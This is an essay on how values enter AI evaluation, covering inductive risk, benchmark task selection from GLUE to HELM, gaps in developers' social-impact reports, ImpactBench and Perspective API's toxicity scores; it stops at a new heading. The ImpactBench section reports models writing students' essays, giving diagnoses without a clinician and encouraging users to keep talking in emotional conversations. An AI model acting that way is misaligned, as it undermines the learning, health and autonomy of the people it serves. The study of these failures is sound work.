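# Values in AI evaluation: how the choice of what to measure shapes AI development

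## What an AI evaluation consists of, and what it would mean for one to be neutral

An AI evaluation is any organised test of an AI system that yields a judgement about its abilities, behaviour or effects. Developers run evaluations while they train a model and advertise the results when they release it. Researchers use them to compare methods, and under the European Union's AI Act they help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items plus a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

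The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues explain in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). A bench mark was a groove in a surface that supported a levelling rod, and surveyors measured heights from it. Two surveyors using the same mark will read the same height, whatever their other disagreements.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces AI benchmarking to a funding problem at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Researchers had promised machine translation and computer vision within months or years and had not come close, and the agency could not tell whether its money had bought any progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combines a concrete problem, public data for building a solution, and separate test data that the builders have not seen. The framework was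 meant to make success independent of what the builders hoped or said.

Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 critical studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, support the view that "no benchmark is neutral". Whether that is right depends on which part of an evaluation the claim refers to.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a health service wants to test a chatbot that will tell people whether their symptoms need emergency care. The testers first choose which quality to measure. They could test whether the bot keeps patients' details private or how well it works in Polish, but they choose safety. Safety is a construct, an abstract quality that testers can measure only through a stand-in, so they define a safe bot as one that sends people to hospital if they need to go and tells the rest to wait. Then they write 200 test items, which are short messages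 describing the symptoms of 100 emergencies and 100 minor complaints.

Doctors on the team decide the correct response to each message, called the reference answer, which here is either "go now" or "wait". The testers give the bot the messages and mark each reply right or wrong. They calculate the percentage of correct replies separately for emergencies and minor complaints, then combine the two percentages into a single number, a step called aggregation. They set a pass mark of 90 per cent and publish the result. If several bots took the test, their scores may go on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems.

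Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a benchmark of this sort into four parts: the problem, the data, the metric (the rule that turns outputs into a score) and the leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, in which a program has to identify handwritten digits in small greyscale images. Current methods get about 99.87 per cent of them right, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. MNIST differs from the symptom test in that people seldom disagree about which digit an image shows.

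A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, and a safety evaluation measures whether it causes or permits harm. The symptom test measures some of both, since a bot that knows no medicine cannot be safe. Evaluations also differ in how much people do during the test. In an automated benchmark, people make all their decisions beforehand and a program does the rest. In red-teaming, testers probe a system for weaknesses and adapt as they go. Guidance on automated tests from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves out red-teaming aimed at safeguards. It also leaves out evaluations of agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, because these raise further questions, such as how to set up the software around the model. When testers must make more decisions during a test, it is harder to claim that they fixed the question in advance.

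### Two kinds of value, and the ideal of keeping one of them out

Every step above involves a preference, but the values behind these preferences are of two kinds. Philosophers of science call some values epistemic (or cognitive), such as accuracy, simplicity, breadth of scope and agreement with other accepted theories. Replicability belongs with them. These values count as epistemic because people take them as signs that a result is true. The other values, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls contextual, are moral, personal, social, political and cultural, such as justice or the protection of nature.

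A tester who wants more items to shrink the margin of error is acting on an epistemic value. Statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acted on the same kind of value when they ran 22 language models on three benchmarks and showed that better statistical modelling estimates uncertainty more efficiently and reveals how hard each item is. Their method improves the measurement whatever people plan to use it for.

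The distinction between epistemic values, such as simplicity, and other values is not sharp. The philosopher Helen Longino has argued that even a preference for simple theories can bring in political values. The distinction still helps identify which goal a choice serves. When critics call a benchmark value-laden, they mean that it depends on moral, social or political values.

The value-free ideal is that scientists should keep those values out of their reasoning as far as they can. The dispute is about gathering evidence and accepting conclusions, since hardly anyone objects to values influencing which problems scientists choose or how results are applied. The ideal differs from the factual claim that scientists *can* keep such values out of the two disputed stages. A person might doubt that claim and still hold the ideal, much as people aim for impartial juries even if they doubt that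 a jury can be fully impartial.

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic defence of this ideal in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). He granted that researchers' values direct their attention and so decide what gets studied. He argued that researchers can then show which means will achieve an end and what pursuing it will sacrifice in other values, but that the choice among ends belongs to the person who acts. The facts, he thought, must hold for anyone, so a correct proof in social science ought to convince even a Chinese reader who has no feeling for his German readers' ethical imperatives and rejects their ideals.

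Weber's critics replied that choosing a subject to study already involves a value judgment. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), Weber treated this as a misunderstanding, because he asked only that researchers keep what they have found separate from whether they like it. He also warned that a speaker can push a preference with special force while appearing to let "the facts speak for themselves", which is also a risk when someone presents a table of scores. Most social scientists have since abandoned Weber's position, though Hammersley (2017) argues that they did so largely because they misunderstood it.

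*Measuring the Machine*, a 2026 work on generative AI, finds that many benchmarks from roughly 2018 to 2023 pass for neutral measures but contain norms about how a model ought to answer. It revives something close to Weber's separation of facts from values by proposing to record which human values a model's outputs match, while leaving open which ones they should match.

### Inductive risk

The most influential objection to the value-free ideal concerns the acceptance of a conclusion, the stage where Weber's defenders feel safest. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so someone must decide how much evidence is enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more assurance before accepting that a drug contains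 no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Suppose the symptom bot missed 2 of its 100 emergencies. With a 95 per cent confidence interval, its true miss rate could be as high as 7 in 100. If the health service wrongly accepts the bot as safe, some people will stay at home with heart attacks, and if it rejects a bot that is safe, people will go on searching the web for advice. A larger test would reduce both risks. For example, 10 misses in 500 emergencies would put the upper limit below 4 in 100. But larger tests cost more money, and whatever size of test the testers choose, they still have to decide which error they would rather risk.

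Testers could try to avoid this value judgment by reporting the evidence and leaving the decision to somebody else. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this division in 1956, and it suits benchmarks because a leaderboard needs no pass mark. Rudner had anticipated this option and answered that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about what that probability is. His answer is too quick, because a tester who writes "2 misses in 100" has accepted something but doesn't need to consider how serious an error would be if nobody could reasonably doubt the count. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, and rebuilds his conclusion for the narrower case of scientists who advise policy makers.

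Isaac Levi offered another defence in 1960. He argued that scientists need not weigh consequences case by case because they follow the standards of their profession, such as the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The value judgments are then built into the standards. This defence is weak for AI evaluation because the standards hardly exist yet. Consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026.

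Heather Douglas gave the stronger reply to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), where she applied the argument to the data rather than the conclusion. Her example was a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists read the same slides of female rat livers three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time. In 1990 the seven experts disagreed on how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote.

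If a pathologist classifies every borderline growth in rats given dioxin as harmless, dioxin will look safer than it is, and regulators will protect the public too little. Classifying them all as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry pays for needless rules. Hiding the doses from pathologists would normally help, but here other liver damage revealed which rats had received high doses. The tumor count that regulators see already depends on these judgments.

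The symptom bot also produces borderline cases. Suppose it replies to a message about chest pain with "This may be nothing, but I would want someone to look at it tonight." A grader has to decide whether that means "go now". The grader's leaning affects the percentage, and anyone who receives only the percentage won't know about it.

Douglas set limits on her argument. Where there is practically no doubt about the right call, the consequences of error hardly matter, and some research, such as work on the coherence of atom beams, has no foreseeable effect on anyone outside the field. Values also can't replace evidence, because wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. On this account, MNIST comes close to being value-free, unlike the symptom test.

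### Three claims that people run together

The claim that evaluations are not neutral can mean three things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Choosing what to measure requires value judgements. No fact about chatbots shows that testing their emergency advice matters more than testing their Polish. Weber would have agreed. Rudner thought the point too weak to support an argument against value-free science, because its defenders treat the choice of problem as something that happens before science starts. To refute the claim, someone would have to produce a procedure that chooses what to test from facts alone. Sampling real conversations and testing whatever people ask about most often still depends on a value judgement, because whoever adopts this method has decided that common requests matter more than rare ones where lives are at stake.

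A much bolder claim is that the score itself contains value judgements, so that testers who cared about different things would get different numbers even when asking the same question. (If it means only that a score inherits the choices made before it, it repeats the claim about selection.) The bolder claim can be tested by giving the bot's 200 replies, with the same marking instructions, to a panel of hospital managers worried about crowding and a panel from a patients' group. If their counts agree, the claim fails for that test. The rat livers are the nearest thing to such an experiment here. The counts did differ, but the readings were years apart and the 1990 panel used a newer classification system. The counts prove that there was room for judgement, but not that anyone's interests influenced the judgements, and Douglas's own argument concerns what readers of slides *ought* to weigh.

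The remaining claim is that evaluations change what gets built. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that influential benchmarks shape research agendas and help determine which methods dominate. This causal claim would be false if researchers and companies carried on as before when a benchmark appeared, or if the benchmark merely followed a shift already under way. The claim is also compatible with a neutral score, since even an accurate speedometer changes how people drive.

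Writers often move between these claims without saying so. *Position* (2026), a paper urging machine-learning researchers to value ideas above rankings, argues that leaderboards are not "neutral scoreboards" because they can entrench imbalances of power. Leaderboards could have that effect whether or not their scores are right. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) calls benchmarks "normative artefacts", partly because they influence research and partly because of inductive risk. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li go further and hold that value-neutral benchmarks are neither possible nor desirable. Whether they are desirable is a separate question, since an unattainable ideal can still be worth approaching.

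### The neutral instrument at its strongest

A careful defender of neutrality can concede that people choose the question for their own reasons and that the answer may affect markets. The defender can still argue that once people have fixed the question, the answer does not depend on what anyone wants.

The mathematics of benchmarking supports the defender. Write *f* for the bot, *x*ᵢ for the *i*-th message, *y*ᵢ for its reference answer and *n* for the number of messages. Let ℓ be a rule that gives 0 for a right reply and 1 for a wrong one. The bot's measured error is then

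R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

the share of messages it got wrong. What the health service cares about is the expected error, the average over all the messages of this kind that the bot might ever receive. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the step from one to the other. The test items must be independent of the model, so that nobody has trained it on them; they must be independent draws from a single population; and there must be enough of them. Nothing in the formula stands for anybody's wishes. The hospital manager and the patients' group will compute the same figure, and so will Weber's Chinese reader.

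Official practice follows this reasoning. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme, aims to provide a "universal rubric" by giving every developer the same metrics and scoring and testing their models on blind data that is not meant for training (Defense One, 2026). Such arrangements are valuable because a company's desire for its model to do well cannot by itself raise the model's score, whereas it could influence the kind of promises that exasperated DARPA.

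The formula takes *y*ᵢ, ℓ and the population of messages as given, and a defender of neutrality has to count all three as parts of the question. This is easy with handwritten digits, because the testers can settle every label before any program runs. With the symptom bot, part of the question stays open until a grader sees a reply that nobody foresaw, so the grader is still partly deciding what the question is while answering it.

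The defence also covers only the narrow statement that the bot agreed with these doctors on a certain share of messages like these. Concluding that the bot is safe requires the further assumption that safety consists in agreeing with these doctors. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general case as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A is the further assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw.

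## How the choice of tasks and dimensions expresses values

The first assumption in drawing a conclusion from a score is that the testers picked the right thing to test. People can check this fairly well for a single product. The health service, for example, can compare its 200 messages with the ones patients send. But developers sell general-purpose models for almost anything people do with language, so somebody has to justify the choice of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that any such justification must appeal to ethical values.

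### Intelligence as a thick concept

Their argument starts from the word "intelligence". Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Anyone who calls a colleague open-minded describes how she responds to evidence and also praises her for it. Health is also a thick concept. The World Health Organization defines it as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and no doctor could apply that definition without some view of what it is to be well. Similarly, someone who calls one model more intelligent than another describes what the two did and also rates one as better.

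The argument then has five steps:

1. To compare systems by intelligence, or by a broad ability such as understanding language, benchmark makers need a list of tasks on which doing well counts as having the ability.
2. The possible tasks are extremely numerous and perhaps infinite, so the makers can include only a few.
3. No task is so general that every AI system ought to face it, so the subject matter does not supply the list.
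4. The makers therefore have to choose by what they want the measurement to achieve outside the laboratory, which means deciding which abilities developers should have a reason to build.
5. Nobody can decide that without a view about which intelligent systems are good for society.

In computer vision, for example, researchers made recognising objects the standard task, although it is only one part of human sight. That choice made a list of correct labels central to the field, which is harmless for objects such as mugs but contentious when companies use the same technique to detect people's gender from photographs. Popular vision benchmarks also left out robustness, although changes to an image too small for a person to see could cause errors in the models that scored best. People who omit robustness accept, usually without saying so, the consequences of using fragile models.

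### The parallel with IQ

Psychologists had this dispute long before AI researchers did. Binet and Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions separate pupils with learning difficulties from the rest. British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into either longer, more academic schooling or shorter, less academic schooling. One modern test contains up to 15 tasks, including vocabulary, visual puzzles and repeating a string of digits, and someone had to choose which tasks to include.

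The best objection to the five steps comes from some psychologists who study intelligence. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman worked out how to estimate the hidden factor behind this pattern, known as *g*. Warne and Burningham, who reported finding *g* in 31 non-Western nations, propose that researchers study *g* instead of intelligence, so that the boundaries of the subject would depend on statistics rather than culture. If AI models showed a similar pattern, the choice of tasks would matter much less, because any broad selection would rank the models in roughly the same order.

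Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that *g* accounts for at most about half of the variation in IQ scores and leaves the boundaries of narrower abilities, such as working memory, unsettled. Psychologists also worry that *g* may change with the set of tasks. Better data might resolve these doubts about how much *g* covers. A more lasting difficulty is that researchers defend IQ tests by pointing to what the scores predict, such as health, schooling and jobs, which matter because people value them. A common factor could be real and still not be the thing to reward. It can also emerge only from the tasks that somebody chose for the test, so a factor common to vocabulary and algebra might have nothing to do with whether a model flatters its users or how much electricity it uses.

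### Why no benchmark covers everything

The step about general tasks relies on *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

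The Common Task Framework, DARPA's response to broken promises, was originally used for narrow jobs such as speech recognition, where anyone could check whether the test resembled the job. Raji and colleagues object that later researchers applied the same format to seeing or understanding language in general, where there is no particular job to compare the test with. One of their two cases is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li described as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". Its makers took their categories from 12 branches of WordNet, an English word hierarchy that other researchers had built for a different purpose. In the 2011 version, 45 per cent of the images came from the United States, compared with 1 per cent from China and 1.2 per cent from India. A search in Hindi would have found quite different pictures of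 a wedding or of spice.

The other case is GLUE, a set of English-language tests from 2018. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down mainly for practical reasons, such as licensing, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. In half of the tasks they kept, a model must judge whether one statement follows from another or do something similar. None of the tasks covers pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond their literal words.

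A sample needn't be complete to be useful. Pollsters can learn about millions of people by questioning a thousand, because they draw their sample from a known population. General benchmarks can't sample tasks this way, because nobody has a register of everything people do with language. For a single product, one can come close by logging what its users ask. This fits Raji and colleagues' recommendation to keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined jobs and to study broader abilities with methods such as audits, error analysis and adversarial testing.

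Their account of GLUE is a problem for Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, who cite it with approval. If the makers chose tasks based on availability and licensing terms, their selection reveals little about which abilities they thought worth encouraging. The five steps are therefore more convincing as a claim about what has to be justified than about what motivated the makers. Whatever the makers' reasons, anyone who treats the score as a measure of progress is assuming that these abilities matter more than the ones left out, and ought to be able to say why.

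### From SuperGLUE to HELM

Models overtook non-expert humans on GLUE within little more than a year of its release. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with a harder set of tasks in the same style. Four of the eight tasks involve answering questions, two involve inference, one tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a writer intends, and one tests whether it can tell which expressions refer to the same thing. Wang and colleagues averaged the eight scores into one number and published a leaderboard. They wanted a simple measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding in English that developers would find hard to game. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this a milestone towards general AI, although eight tasks in written English are limited evidence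 for that claim.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford (2022) first drew up a taxonomy of situations in which people might use a language model, defining each as a combination of a task, a domain and a language. From this they chose 16 core scenarios, and they scored models on seven categories of metric, including bias and efficiency as well as accuracy. A taxonomy lets readers see which combinations nobody has tested. GLUE had none, so readers could spot its gaps only if they already knew what to look for.

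Liang and colleagues also defended their selection, HELM, as a social choice. They called tasks and metrics "complex and contested social constructs" and wanted to help show whether models benefit society. They argued that measuring several qualities together helps stop people from treating everything except accuracy as secondary, but granted that a single number can be appropriate when someone needs a simple basis for a decision. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite HELM as a good example of handling values openly. Openness lets outsiders challenge a selection but doesn't make it right, and a mostly Stanford team still decided which uses were socially important.

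Both benchmarks are now historical. The full HELM suite has 42 scenarios, 16 core and 26 more targeted, and a smaller version called HELM Lite takes less computing to run. According to *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), HELM Lite's ten scenarios cover general knowledge, science, medicine, law, stories, translation and mathematics. None of them covers toxicity. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a separate safety leaderboard, which combined five benchmarks across six categories of risk, including fraud, harassment and deception, and tested 24 models. One of those benchmarks, which checks whether models refuse harmful requests, is now listed as saturated on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, meaning that it no longer separates models well. In December 2025, *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) added a leaderboard of seven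 Arabic-language benchmarks.

Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM's code since 1 June 2026, and they will add no new features or evaluations. Liang and colleagues had called HELM a "living benchmark" that would change with technology and social concerns. Its list of concerns is now fixed, and anyone who uses HELM adopts that list.

### What developers leave out

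Benchmark makers take some of their priorities from the field around them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point to *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), for which Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The most common values were performance, generalisation, building on past work, quantitative evidence, efficiency and novelty. None of these directly concerns the people a model will affect. Birhane and colleagues argue that the six values only look purely technical and tend to support the centralisation of power. The claim about centralisation is harder to accept than the list, since efficiency can also help a small laboratory compete with a large one.

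Model releases offer more recent evidence. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven dimensions:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups of people
- environmental costs
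- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 on a dimension if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the way Reuel and colleagues gathered their material. They searched for outside studies by topic, so they were bound to find studies that evaluated something on their list, but they took developers' reports whatever those covered. The differences among developers avoid this problem. These are the averages for six of them:

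| Developer | Sensitive content | Bias | Unequal performance | Environment | Financial cost | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
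| Mistral | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only about 8 per cent of developers' reports covered the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can't easily fill that gap, or the gaps on cost and energy, because only the developer knows how many labellers it hired or how much computing it used. Outsiders also study some models far more than others, with American models studied most and Chinese ones second.

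Developers may leave a quality out of their evaluations because they don't care about it or because nobody knows how to measure it. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that build models, and heard both explanations. One interviewee said that bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it. Another thought that sensitive content got more attention because it is easier to define.

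Scores for reporting environmental costs help separate the two explanations. In the last three quarters of 2022, developers' average score ranged from 1.43 to 2.25. From the middle of 2023 it never exceeded 0.8. The early averages cover only four to seven models a quarter, but they show that developers could report environmental costs when they wanted to. One interviewee said that the environment had become a sensitive subject and that companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad. Reuel and colleagues report a similar decline for bias, which an interviewee said is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The quarterly averages are weaker evidence of that decline, since the bias score for the third quarter of 2025 was the highest since early 2023.

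This is better evidence that values shape evaluation than anything in the history of GLUE, because people gave their reasons. The same interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. These priorities are values too, although they don't appear in a model's documentation.

Reuel and colleagues also had to choose their dimensions. They excluded the evaluations that developers carry out with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because these cover subjects such as biosecurity. A company that spent heavily on checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen would get no credit for that work in the table. Someone most concerned about catastrophes would identify different gaps in evaluation.

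### ImpactBench: from ability to effects on people

Researchers led by the MIT Media Lab designed ImpactBench, released in 2026, to measure whether a model's behaviour supports or undermines the person talking to it, rather than how well the model performs a task. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues assembled 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric covers a behaviour that is labelled good or harmful. Helping a student reason towards an answer is labelled good, and making value judgements on the user's behalf is labelled harmful. A model passes a metric if it shows the good behaviour or doesn't show the harmful one.

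Each metric has three basic situations, each with a version for teenagers and a version for adults. Testing ten models this way produces 48,540 conversations. One AI model plays the user, with a persona, an ordinary goal and a hidden goal of drawing out the failure. Another reads the finished conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1 per cent. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. The models did worst on learning, where they showed 45.9 per cent of the good behaviours and avoided 16.3 per cent of the harmful ones, often because they did a student's analysis for them. In one conversation, a model first asked for the student's own ideas but ended up writing the whole essay. In physical health,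 the models showed 72.9 per cent of the good behaviours but avoided only 34.9 per cent of the harmful ones, largely because they offered diagnoses and recommended medicines without involving a clinician.

A conventional benchmark would count some of these failures as successes, because a model that writes the essay well has performed the task. ImpactBench therefore supports the claim that the choice of dimension can reverse the verdict on the same behaviour. Its labels are also debatable. An office worker on a deadline may not consider it a harm to have a report written for her, and a person who cannot reach a doctor may welcome a diagnosis.

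MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* acknowledges limits to its figures. Experts judged 81.4 per cent of a sample of conversations realistic, but said that 70.9 per cent put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The results therefore come from a stress test and don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. An outside panel's majority verdict matched the AI judge in 83.3 per cent of cases, but the panel covered only 18 of the 809 metrics. On some of those, the experts hardly agreed among themselves, with a coefficient as low as 0.121 (1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), so matching their majority means little. Rankings also shifted with the weights, and the paper declines to name a best model.

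A more basic limit is that ImpactBench measures what models do, and its makers infer the effect on people from that, so the benchmark only partly changes the dimension being measured. MIT Media Lab concedes that a model could pass a test of supporting users' agency without any user becoming more autonomous.

### Whether values choose only the question

Weber's defenders can accept nearly all of this, since they deny only that values affect the answer. In their view, a SuperGLUE score or an ImpactBench pass rate is simply correct or incorrect.

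The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose work on IQ guides much of Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's argument, separates neutrality from impartiality in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004). She thinks it is a mistake to demand that science be neutral, meaning that it neither presupposes nor supports any moral or political judgements. She still requires it to be impartial, meaning that scientists accept a theory only because of the evidence and epistemic values, whatever anyone's politics. She holds that values become illegitimate when they drive an inquiry to a conclusion fixed in advance.

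Anderson's example is research on divorce. The psychologist Judith Wallerstein thought of divorce as trauma and loss, and studied people she met through clinical work. A feminist team led by Abigail Stewart thought of it as both a loss and a chance to grow. They found families through court records and asked them how they felt, and 70 per cent of the women said their personalities had improved. Anderson thinks Wallerstein's value-laden idea of divorce was a legitimate starting point, but that her sample was flawed because people who cope well seldom turn up in a clinic.

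Stewart's team also got results they disliked. Some children seemed to suffer from regular visits by their fathers, and further analysis traced the harm to families in which the parents were still fighting. The team then decided to examine a welcome result just as closely. They had found that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time, but mothers who had stayed at home before the divorce turned out to do worse if they took a job. The team's values determined which results they examined further, but they still found evidence against what they had hoped was true.

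So far Anderson's account favours the objection, but she adds that a study can be accurate in everything it reports and still be more likely to find evidence for one side of a controversy. For example, ImpactBench would have reported a pass rate of 68.7 per cent if it had included only its 460 good behaviours, and 53.1 per cent if it had included only its 349 harmful ones. Both reports would have been accurate, but a minister who read one would form a different opinion of the same ten models from a minister who read the other. Even if values had influenced only the question, they would still have affected what each minister concluded.

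The decision to look at groups separately also expresses values. Stewart's team did so because they doubted that one way of life suits everybody. On ImpactBench, the overall differences between teenagers and adults were modest, but the models were 26.7 points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try. Testers who assumed that age made no difference would have had no reason to compare the two groups.

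Anderson's rule also raises a question about ImpactBench. In emotional conversations, the models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7 per cent of the time. This may be a real and nearly universal fault, or the simulated user's hidden goal may make the test almost impossible to pass. If so, the design nearly fixes the conclusion in advance. Putting trained counsellors in the model's place in the same conversations would help show which explanation is right.

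Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li take a position close to Anderson's. They say that once people have settled background questions, such as the tasks and the standards of validity, they should evaluate the research by epistemic values alone. Their claim that value-neutral benchmarks are impossible therefore applies only to the choice of tasks and dimensions and to conclusions that use a thick term. Concluding that a model "undermines learning" requires an opinion about how people should live, but reporting that it wrote the essay in five conversations out of six does not. The claim doesn't justify dismissing a count because one dislikes the values of the people who made it.

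This does not make the values a matter of taste either. Anderson argues that people can learn from experience that they valued the wrong thing, as when someone takes up politics eagerly and finds it hollow. MIT Media Lab says that linking its scores to longer-term outcomes for people is an essential next step. If students whose chatbots wrote their outlines learned more than other students, its researchers would have to relabel writing outlines for students as good behaviour.

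## How definitions, reference answers and judges carry values into a score

After testers choose to measure a quality such as toxicity, someone has to decide what the word means, which replies count as toxic and who judges the borderline cases. Each decision can bring values or mistakes into the score, and critics of benchmarks don't always separate the two.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A kitchen scale doesn't raise the same difficulty, because people agree about what weight is.

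### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a four-level framework from political science, where researchers have long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that states what someone would have to observe. The measurement instruments, such as labelling guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, apply that definition. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

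Their example is text that demeans social groups. Testers might decide to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Research in linguistics and social psychology gives them patterns to look for, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease. They count how often each pattern occurs in a model's output and add up the counts, which treats every pattern as equally bad. People with disabilities might then object that the patterns don't include calling them "inspirational".

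Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to separate disputes about the definition, such as whether "inspirational" is demeaning, from disputes about the instrument, such as whether the labellers counted correctly. Anyone the definition affects can join the first kind of dispute, but outsiders find the second much harder to follow. Wallach and colleagues find that most evaluators build a test without first defining the term it is meant to measure, which leaves the choice of meaning to whoever labels the data. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests of stereotyping, paid online workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

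### How toxicity got its meaning

For almost ten years, the standard way to measure toxicity was Perspective API, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. HELM used it too. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Its four levels look like this:

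| Level | Toxicity in Perspective API |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people call toxic, from swearing to threats |
| Systematised concept | A comment that is rude or unreasonable and will probably drive people out of a discussion |
| Instruments | Comments that people have labelled, a classifier trained on them, and a cut-off such as 0.7 |
| Measurements | A score for each text, or the share of a model's replies above the cut-off |

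Defining toxicity by whether a comment drives people away settles a contested meaning, so an insult that entertains most readers and hurts one of them might not count as toxic. The definition also contains a factual claim, that such comments make people leave, and the evidence for that is mixed. In one experiment, people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

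Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions let labellers count a comment as toxic if it was either. A rude remark that nobody minded could therefore be labelled toxic, and a researcher who had read only the published definition wouldn't know.

Perspective also scores a text without knowing who wrote it or to whom. An early version wrongly rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, a fault that Jigsaw itself published. The right score is less clear for slurs that a group has reclaimed, because some people find them offensive whoever says them.

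Other faults were unrelated to anyone's values. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity test.

Developers made such errors harder to find by using Perspective both to clean training data and to grade the finished model. The tool flags African-American English too often, so cleaning data with it removes too much of that dialect, and developers can't detect the loss by grading the model with the same tool. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw's openness is one reason so many of these faults are known, and that closed competitors may be no better.

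### How many benchmarks define what they measure

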